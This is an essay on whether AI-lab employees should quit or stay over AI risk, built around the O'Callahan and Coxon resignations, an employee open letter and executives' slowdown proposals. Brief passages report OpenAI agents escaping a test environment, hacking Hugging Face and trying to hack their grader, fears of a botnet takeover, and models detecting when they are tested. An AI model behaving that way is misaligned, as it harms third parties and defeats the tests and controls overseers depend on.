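In July 2026 O'Callahan joined more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies in signing Pacing the Frontier, an open letter. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) asked those who wanted to "win the AI race" where the finish line was, and answered people who thought cooperation with China was impossible. He argued that keeping control of AI is as much in the Chinese government's interest as anyone's, that both sides would need ways to verify an agreement, and that the leading Chinese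 companies publish their models, so everyone would notice if they stopped. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a company can keep publishing one model while it trains a better one in secret.

By September he had changed his mind about the job. His team was working on a new generation of chips, and he told colleagues that its ultimate aim was to make AI much cheaper and quicker to respond, which he did not think was good for people. He looked for another role within Google, but found it "practically impossible" to join a project that would not speed up AI. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports the rest of his reasoning from his posts on X. He wrote that millions of people contribute to accelerating AI, so his slowing down would have a minimal but nonzero effect, and that some of his skills are uncommon. He had considered trying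 to influence events from inside DeepMind, but the effect he could have there did not seem significant either, and he could also have some influence from outside.

He seems to have stopped judging the job by its distance from the model and started judging it by the team's purpose, since nothing in his account suggests that his tools had moved any closer to a trained model since the previous November. This is close to Pauer-Studer's test of complicity, which compares a person's description of the work with the aims of the organisation behind it. His religion mattered too. He had already written in 2025 that "if we don't do it, someone else will" is less persuasive to people who expect God to judge their own part. In his resignation letter, as quoted in 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report, he told colleagues that a follower of Jesus should not turn a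 blind eye to the effects of his work.

If dangerous AI is two years away and a better chip-design tool takes four years to produce better chips, the tool cannot bring the danger any closer. Judged by consequences alone, O'Callahan's reason for leaving is therefore weaker the faster he thinks AI is moving, unless the dangerous period lasts long enough for the later chips to matter.

He insisted the timing was a coincidence. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had made headlines earlier that month, but O'Callahan had long planned a backpacking trip with friends for the following Monday and wanted to leave his job first.

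### Uncertain doom

O'Callahan calls the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) real but uncertain, and finds that alarming in itself. He does not put the chance at 100%, but thinks it is probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future "inherently irresponsible".

"Not 100%" could still mean 90%, and ten months earlier he had expected a disaster of some kind. But his argument would work just as well for someone much more hopeful. A regulator who learned that an airliner had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing on each flight would ground it, even though the next flight would probably land safely. An optimist could object that people will also die because of delay, or that other companies will fly the same plane with worse pilots. Those objections are about what stopping would achieve, so a lower estimate of doom would not settle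 them.

### A small share of a large harm

An effect as small as O'Callahan's can still matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example of this in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred villagers each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and a hundred armed bandits each steal one bowl. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has made any villager noticeably hungrier.

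Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could become innocent by rearranging the theft. He proposed that when a harm comes in degrees and it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable amount, each act does a hundredth of that harm. He did not apply this to all-or-nothing cases such as elections, where a vote that doesn't change the winner may contribute nothing.

Suppose that a million people together bring very capable AI forward by one year, and that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths, or 80 for each contributor, although each has moved the date by only about 32 seconds. If the extra risk is a hundredth of a point, each contributor's share falls to 0.8 of a death. But roughly 60 million people die every year, and if having the AI a year sooner prevented 1% of those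 deaths, each contributor would also have saved 0.6 of a life. Apart from the world population and the number of annual deaths, these figures are made up, but they show that one person's share of the harm can be serious even when it is divided among a million people. The size of the total harm, and whether it is a harm at all once the benefits are counted, matter far more than the number of contributors.

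Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), warned against this kind of division. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. If you count your share of the rescue as 25 lives, you will stay, and ten people you could have saved will die. This is the replaceability argument again, and it supports anyone at Google who thinks a successor will simply take over O'Callahan's work.

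But Parfit did not think that having no noticeable effect excuses anyone. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, each victim wired to a machine. Each torturer presses a button that turns up all the machines by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand presses the victims are in agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own, so people should consider the set as well as their own act.

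Shelly Kagan replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that this appeal to sets is unnecessary. He argued that the victim feels worse at the end than at the beginning, so at least one step must change how the victim feels, and every torturer risks taking that step. Julia Nefsky objected that a vague boundary may have no such step, just as no single added grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap.

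Kagan's approach suits chip design fairly well, because chips have deadlines. Suppose that a design that misses its slot at the factory has to wait 13 weeks for the next one, and that O'Callahan's tools save one week. If the team is equally likely to finish at any point in those 13 weeks, the saved week has a one in 13 chance of catching an earlier slot and saving 13 weeks, so the average saving is one week. Mark Budolfson has pointed out that such averages work poorly for food shoppers, because slack in the supply chain absorbs their purchases. A chip project with six spare weeks in its schedule has similar slack, and O'Callahan's week would usually just add to it. But managers who notice a lot of slack may plan the next chip more tightly, so the saved week may still speed up that chip.

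Walter Sinnott-Armstrong took a harder line in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an essay about driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He could find no sound principle that made the drive wrong, and thought people's real duty was to get governments to act on the climate. O'Callahan agrees about the need for government action. But a full-time specialist with rare skills is not much like a Sunday driver, and he can both quit his work and lobby governments. Two weeks after resigning, O'Callahan used his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*, to set out what New Zealand should do about AI.

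The objection I find most troublesome for Parfit's view is that the set has no obvious edge.

If an act is wrong merely because it is part of what speeds AI up, then the accountant who pays the chip team's bills may be acting wrongly, and so may everyone with a chatbot subscription. O'Callahan's "millions" would have to stop almost everything they do. Anyone who wants to act on his reasoning needs a way to tell which work speeds AI up enough to justify quitting it.

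### What counts as acceleration

One way to sort the work is to count what other people must still do before it yields a more capable model.

| Work | How it raises capability | What others must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | Gets more computation from chips the lab already has | Very little, as the current training run benefits |
| Chips | Each dollar buys more computation | Make and install the chips, then train or run models on them |
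| Products | Sales and user data support the next model | Spend the money, or train on the data |
| Evaluations | Scores show developers where a model is weak | Find a way to fix the weakness |
| Safety methods | Some make models follow instructions better, while others only detect bad behaviour | Very little for the former, a good deal for the latter |

O'Callahan's tools contribute to AI less directly than chips do, since someone first had to use the tools to design a chip. That supports what he thought in 2025. But how directly work contributes is a poor guide to how much it contributes. An infrastructure engineer who makes a $500 million training run 2% more efficient saves $10 million. If a chip tool makes computation 1% cheaper for a company that spends $100 billion on it, the saving is $1 billion, a hundred times as much, though it comes years later.

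The work's other uses also matter. An evaluation can give a lab a reason to hold a model back, which a faster chip never does. Cheaper chips let hospitals and schools run existing models for less, and a defender of O'Callahan's old team could fairly call that a benefit. But the same chips will also train the next model, and the engineer who designs them has no say in how the company allocates them.

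His own plans are hard to judge by this test. He intends to keep maintaining rr and Pernosco, and to study how AI agents debug code and whether debugging tools can make them better at it. He also wants his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human". Suppose an agent fixes 50 bugs out of 100 on its own and 60 with a replay debugger. Everyone who installs the debugger immediately has a more capable agent, without new chips or another training run. By the measure in the table, this is considerably closer to capabilities work than the job he gave up. A frontier lab could use the tool on its own software, or train its next model on records of successful debugging sessions.

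There are decent replies. Far more people need working software than work at the frontier labs, and a recording of what a program did helps a human check an agent's repair instead of just trusting it. The effect on the frontier may be tiny compared with that of a new generation of Google chips. If every tool an agent can use counts as acceleration, then compilers and search engines do too, and the word is no longer useful. O'Callahan has also said he wants to enjoy the benefits of AI cautiously, so he is not against people getting more out of the models they have.

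Still, "unambiguously" is too strong. Studying how agents fail at debugging is easier to defend than building a tool that prevents those failures, and a tool that mainly shows a person what the agent changed is easier to defend than one that lets the agent work unattended. He could choose among these as he goes. If he applied the same standard he applied to Google, he would drop the project if its ultimate purpose was to make agents faster.

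### How other engineers took it

Google declined to comment on the resignation. Financial Express and 凤凰网 described it as one of a series of departures over safety, but quoted no other engineer's opinion of it. In early November O'Callahan spent a long weekend walking on Great Barrier Island with a group of eight that included many former colleagues from Google's Auckland office, so his decision does not seem to have stopped them from spending time with him, whatever they thought of his reasons.

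O'Callahan's 2025 tour gives better evidence of how engineers received his worries while he was still one of them. He expected prickly conversations but found people surprisingly ready to talk, though nobody he met had raised the subject first. They generally doubted that AI matching human abilities would be good for humanity on balance, but they thought it was inevitable and that DeepMind would probably build it better than anyone else who might. He also heard that some of the strongest critics had already left, as Hirschman would have predicted, which may help explain why those who remained were so quiet. He asked a number of colleagues whether Google would follow OpenAI in offering erotic chat. Some said they would quit if it did, and he noticed that this was a clearer limit for them than the threats to human existence.

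## Jacob Coxon: a public resignation and its effects

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic that day and was leaving the industry. His resignation had been in the news for more than two weeks when O'Callahan left Google. Coxon had done pretraining research for three years, so his job was much closer to Ruth's than O'Callahan's was. He had worked first at OpenAI and then, for only four months, at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two.

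Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026). Rotblat kept his reasons secret, so Coxon's case is a much better test of what a public resignation can do.

### Coxon's argument

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, by the journalist Andy Revkin (2026), reprints the seven short posts in which Coxon made his case. Coxon expects that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power, and he sees no sign of progress slowing. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

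Coxon says people at OpenAI and Anthropic keep building AI for different reasons. In his view, many at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but believe that nobody else in the race will act responsibly, so they must build it first despite the risk.

Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is narrower than the headlines suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself rather than to any particular broken rule.

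Anthropic had already removed from its safety policy, in February, a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, AFP reported in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and everyone would be less safe.

Coxon rejected this argument for two reasons. He thought a private company had no right to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. He also thought that rushing to solve alignment during a race made sense only for someone with "extraordinary confidence" that no better path existed, and he believed one did. In his view, the summer's hacking incidents had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models.

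Whether the second reason works depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab wins the race, 20% if a careless one wins, and 3% if the labs agree to slow down. The careful lab can either race or drop out and campaign for an agreement, which then has probability p. If it drops out, the risk is (20 − 17p)%, which is below 10% only when p is above 59%. On these figures, Anthropic can defend racing without extraordinary confidence. But if the careful lab is only slightly safer than its rival, with an 18% chance of catastrophe if it wins, dropping out is safer whenever p is above 12%.

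A lab can race and campaign at the same time, as Anthropic says it does. Coxon would presumably reply that people in a race are poor judges of p. He told Axios that he had sometimes sensed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. But researchers can call for different conditions without resigning, and people were soon disputing whether they must also quit.

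### Agreement from inside, doubt from outside

By the afternoon of 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune's AI reporter Emily Forlini (2026). X counts repeat viewings, so fewer people than that saw it, but still far more than usually see a researcher's farewell post. Forlini complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do. That is a little harsh, because he did mention pacing agreements and a possible ban, though ordinary readers cannot bring about either.

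The most important reply came the same day from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from current models low. His estimate runs to 2036, whereas Coxon had written about the end of the decade, so it doesn't quite confirm Coxon's timing.

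Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents Coxon as finding the logic of the race too weak to justify continuing his work, and Hubinger as finding the same logic good enough. Their jobs may explain part of the difference, since Coxon's work made models more capable and Hubinger's aims to make them safe. They could agree about the danger, and even about which jobs are defensible, and Coxon could still be right to leave and Hubinger right to stay.

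Other current staff also spoke up. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that concern rises with seniority. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, quotes messages from an internal Anthropic chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote, and another was glad that Coxon had taken the group chat public. A source chose which messages to show the reporter, so we can't tell from them how many staff agreed, but they make it hard to believe that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears.

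Lambert accepted that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group at the labs shares his views. It bothered him that the claim about extinction was the one that reached the general public. He thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, while attacks on critical infrastructure or AI-assisted biological weapons are well worth debating. In his view, fear is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement will go as fast as the labs expect, because people still have to build the models and allocate computing power, and AI remains weak at some kinds of reasoning.

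Lambert added that many lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with something like religious energy. If he is right, Marks's remark about seniority could mean that senior people worry more because they have seen more, or that the people who worried most joined earliest and rose furthest. In the second case, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Not all sceptics wanted the public to calm down. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he was appalled that employees of an American company would describe their product as a threat to human life and carry on, and he found the replies from Hubinger and Marks more shocking than the resignation. He wanted the labs to stop developing agents that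 run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools, which he thought they could do with almost no loss of revenue. He also suggested that Congress might step in.

### What happened afterwards, and how much of it he caused

Within days, politicians and chief executives were calling for caution. A good deal had already happened before Coxon posted, so these calls can't simply be credited to him. The dates below come mainly from Nolan, The Korea Times and The Straits Times.

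| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Lab employees, O'Callahan among them, sign the open letter Pacing the Frontier. |
| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumes under tighter controls. On the 28th it starts training a significantly more powerful model. |
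| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns. |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger publicly agrees with him. |
| 9 September | Anthropic says it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. OpenAI says it would slow or stop systems it could not properly safeguard. |
| 11 September | Representative Ro Khanna calls the episode a wake-up call and asks for an AI regulator. |
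| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that labs must slow the pace of improvement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agree. |

The Hugging Face attack could have caused nearly everything below it in the table, including Coxon's resignation. He said such incidents had increased his fears until something "snapped". When one event frightens both a researcher and his chief executive, the researcher will often speak first because he has fewer people to consult. Amodei had also signed the July letter, so his view was not new in September, and he may have begun his 3,800-word essay before Coxon posted anything.

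OpenAI's case is even clearer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman later expressed the same hope in much the same terms when he told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On the day Pachocki published, two days before Coxon quit, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) noticed in *Pacing consensus* that a consensus was forming at the top of the industry.

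Coxon's resignation was one of several influences that week. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast on the day Coxon resigned. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to tell investors about its risks, perhaps including existential ones. Hubinger's reply also gave reporters a number from a serving employee, so nobody can separate the effect of the resignation from that of the reply.

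The best evidence of Coxon's influence is what people said they were responding to. Hubinger and Marks answered him by name. The Anthropic chat was about him, and the New York Times reported that after he posted, workers at several labs urged their executives to pause. Hubinger and Marks already held these views, but the resignation probably prompted them to say so publicly, at least that week.

His effect on politicians is plausible but harder to establish. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain had asked for a multinational treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders had already wanted to suspend AI development for some time, so he needed little persuasion from Coxon.

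For the executives the evidence is weak. The resignation may have affected when they spoke, and perhaps how strongly, more than what they believed.

It is unclear from this whether anyone trained models more slowly. The only training halt in the table came before Coxon left. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood with protesters outside its headquarters, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The company was valued at about $1.3 trillion at the end of that day's trading. Coxon accused it of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. Ten days earlier, he had told an audience at Stanford University that the labs say they support slowing down, without meaning it, so that their employees don't leave en masse. If he is right, the September statements are poor evidence of a slowdown, though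 they suggest that executives take the threat of departures seriously.

The replaceability argument applies to warnings as well as to work. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thought that by September the ground had dried out. If he was right, another warning would probably have set off the same debate before long. If that would have happened six weeks later, Coxon brought the debate forward by six weeks, which could still matter a great deal if the labs are as close to self-improving AI as he fears.

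### Why earlier exits drew less attention

Others, some of them more distinguished, had left AI labs with warnings before Coxon did. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, got about a million views in the first 48 hours after he resigned in February 2026, less than a hundredth of Coxon's total after a similar time.

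Seniority can't explain the difference, since Hinton was far more senior than Coxon. The kind of job might, because Coxon had been making the models more capable. Leike and Sharma worked on safety, and a cynic can say that safety researchers are bound to find danger. Coxon was also leaving the lab with the best reputation for caution, which had largely escaped this sort of rebuke, although Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier to far less effect. Perhaps the biggest difference is that colleagues still at the lab immediately backed Coxon up.

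The money Coxon gave up is a poor explanation for the attention his resignation received. His posts did not mention it, and they already had over 115 million views when Axios reported that he had left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Kokotajlo had been ready to give up more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its non-criticism agreement, expecting to lose shares he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth. Far fewer people heard about his refusal, though it helped bring about a change at OpenAI. After press reports about the agreements, the company released former staff from them, and he kept his shares.

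A clear message probably helps. Sharma's two-page letter, with footnotes, warned of interconnected crises well beyond AI and announced that he would become "invisible" and study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggests how some readers took it. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI the same week, wrote clearly in The New York Times, but about advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that the company's need for revenue would lead it to break its own rules about what users had confided. That worry is serious, but it doesn't make people fear for their lives.

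Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years in safety work. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes him calling the race a "very risky gamble". Adler said that no lab had a solution to alignment, that a responsible lab could not stop others from cutting corners, and that he wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to raise a family. Coxon made nearly the same argument, with the same gambling metaphor, but Adler's statement had no comparable effect. This makes it harder to argue that clarity was decisive in Coxon's case.

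The remaining explanation is timing, which Lichtenberg favours. In May 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and the public was mostly amazed by it. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in one poll thought building data centres rapidly was a bad idea, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, just as Sharma and Hitzig were leaving. This can explain why people were ready to think badly of AI companies, but people angry about electricity bills are not necessarily worried about extinction. Lambert points to two developments closer to Coxon's subject, the Hugging Face attack and striking mathematical results from OpenAI, which both made outsiders suspect that AI was becoming powerful.

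Luck probably played a part too. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an availability cascade from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A detail as trivial as which accounts shared a post first can start this process, which spreads true and false claims equally well. Coxon's 150 million views are therefore no reason to think he is more likely to be right than Adler.

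Only one of the seven departures drew wide attention, so almost anything unique to Coxon's case could explain it. A researcher planning to resign in public can reasonably conclude that a short, specific statement is better than a long, vague one, and that it helps to have colleagues ready to confirm it. She can't count on good timing, and Lambert thinks Coxon himself had no idea what was coming.

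Tech Brew's *One exit after another* doubted in February that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would be the ones to slow AI development. The record up to then mostly supports this. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left, and the company kept releasing models. The clearest success was the end of OpenAI's non-criticism agreements, but these were a narrow practice that was embarrassing to defend and easy to drop, and slowing down would be a broader and harder change.

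### The cost of leaving as evidence

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from boosting Anthropic's valuation, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks his warning was advertising. Suppose that 1 in 50 sincere researchers would resign two months before their first shares vest, but only 1 in 1,000 insincere researchers would. A sincere researcher is then 20 times as likely to resign, so a listener who was 50% sure that Coxon meant what he said should be about 95% sure after his resignation.

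The result of the calculation would be the same if AI were harmless. However, much of what he wrote was about other people's beliefs, and his sincerity is stronger evidence for those claims. An honest person who has worked at both companies is a good witness to what his colleagues say in private.

The size of Coxon's sacrifice is uncertain. If he had stayed for the two months, some of his shares would have vested shortly before Anthropic went public. AFP observed in Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires on the day trading began. But he still held shares in OpenAI, of undisclosed value, which may have made the Anthropic shares easier to give up.

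At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon why he had not given up those shares. Coxon replied "I like money, bro", which NDTV used as the title of its article. He agreed that it was "blood money" and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. After several days of ridicule, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, but did not name any.

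His critics had a point about hypocrisy, since he was hoping to profit from a company that he accused of gambling with people's lives, but they had much less of a point about his honesty. A temporary ban on improving models would probably make OpenAI shares less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest for as long as he kept them. People also don't always hold shares in a private company by choice. In July, Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) had profiled another former OpenAI researcher, who held $700,000 of equity that he considered overvalued. Coxon didn't use that excuse, though. The shares he had quietly given up in September are stronger evidence of conviction than a promise made under public pressure.

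At Stanford he also said he was not sure leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He said he might go back. On 19 November he told AFP that he would still like to do safety research but thought there was too little time left for it. He planned to join a non-profit instead, and said only political action would slow the companies down.

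## Staff and executives who stay and ask for a slowdown

Most lab employees who think AI is moving too fast have kept their jobs. Six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than a thousand of them signed a letter asking for the means to slow it down. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had each published proposals for a slowdown. Apart from some short pauses, both companies continued to build more capable models.

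### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* is a short statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. Their one request is that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

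An employee can sign the letter without thinking that progress is too fast today, and without promising to work more slowly, change teams or leave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this a strength in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, because people who thought it too early to slow down could still agree to prepare for a slowdown.

The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy, and 1,324 a few days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer from OpenAI, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. In an early count that Mowshowitz reprints, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff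 totals came from LinkedIn and include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was presumably higher.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the signatories agreed on little else. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow a deadly race together to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who sounded most like Ruth, used to wish that big gains in training were easier to find and now partly wishes they were harder.

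Soares, who had asked people in 2023 to stop advancing capabilities, thought the letter was decent but far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about extinction from AI, someone would close the bridge immediately. He wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop, and he disliked the word "pace". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter that used it.

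How much the soft wording matters depends on who the letter is for. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes talks to policymakers said that policymakers find such letters very useful, because they know they can't judge the subject themselves and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Another reader doubted that the letter would work. The letter that OpenAI staff signed in 2023 to bring Altman back pressured the company's own board, whereas this one was addressed to Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily endorse it because it required nothing of them, and both did so within about a day.

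### What the executives proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), the head of a frontier lab, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

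Amodei had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He still thinks the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But current models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

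His plan has three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned some of this into principles for a law. The principles include mandatory risk assessments and tests, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release, and a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop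 the next one. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between labs instead of law. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which is lower for better models. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing blindly among four words.

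Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two men would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and they asked other labs to promise the same.

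Neither OpenAI essay gives a figure for the first limit. Diario TI adds that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within the limit in pretraining and still make the model much more capable afterwards.

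Governments were less enthusiastic than the executives. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". By Amodei's account, the White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents and recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

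### Racing while asking for a speed limit

A fisherman can keep fishing while he campaigns for a catch limit without being a hypocrite, and the executives say they are in the same position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. A table with invented numbers shows when that defence works. Two labs each choose whether to race or slow down for a year. In each pair, the first number is Lab A's outcome and the second is Lab B's, and higher numbers are better.

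| Choices | If racing is merely worse for everyone | If two racers ruin each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| A races, B slows down | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Both race | 4, 4 | −100, −100 |

With the payoffs in the middle column, Lab A does better by racing whether Lab B slows down (10 instead of 8) or races (4 instead of 1). The same is true of Lab B, so both race and get 4, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both slowed down. A rule that fines any racer more than 3 points would make slowing down the better choice in every case. A lab that races today and campaigns for such a rule is consistent, because it prefers 8 to 4 but can't get 8 by slowing down alone.

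The right-hand column differs only in what happens when both labs race. If Lab B is certain to race, Lab A now gets 1 by slowing down and −100 by racing, so "they will do it anyway" becomes a reason to slow down. Lab A can still sincerely want a common rule, but the lack of one no longer excuses its racing. This version also creates a bad incentive, because a lab that convinces its rival it will never slow down may frighten the rival into giving way. Announcing that nobody can stop alone therefore helps to keep the race going.

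For real labs, ruin is possible but not certain. In the middle column, a lab whose rival is racing gains 3 points by racing too. Suppose that also raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The lab is then better off racing only if it rates the harm from a catastrophe at less than 30 points, ten times what it would lose by falling behind. Someone who means extinction by "catastrophe" can hardly rate the harm that low.

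An executive who takes extinction seriously has to argue that his lab's racing adds almost nothing to the risk, or even reduces it. Amodei argues this. He thinks a careful company in the lead pulls the others towards better practices, and he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic's racing is defensible depends on which effect is larger, and the fact that rivals are racing too doesn't settle that.

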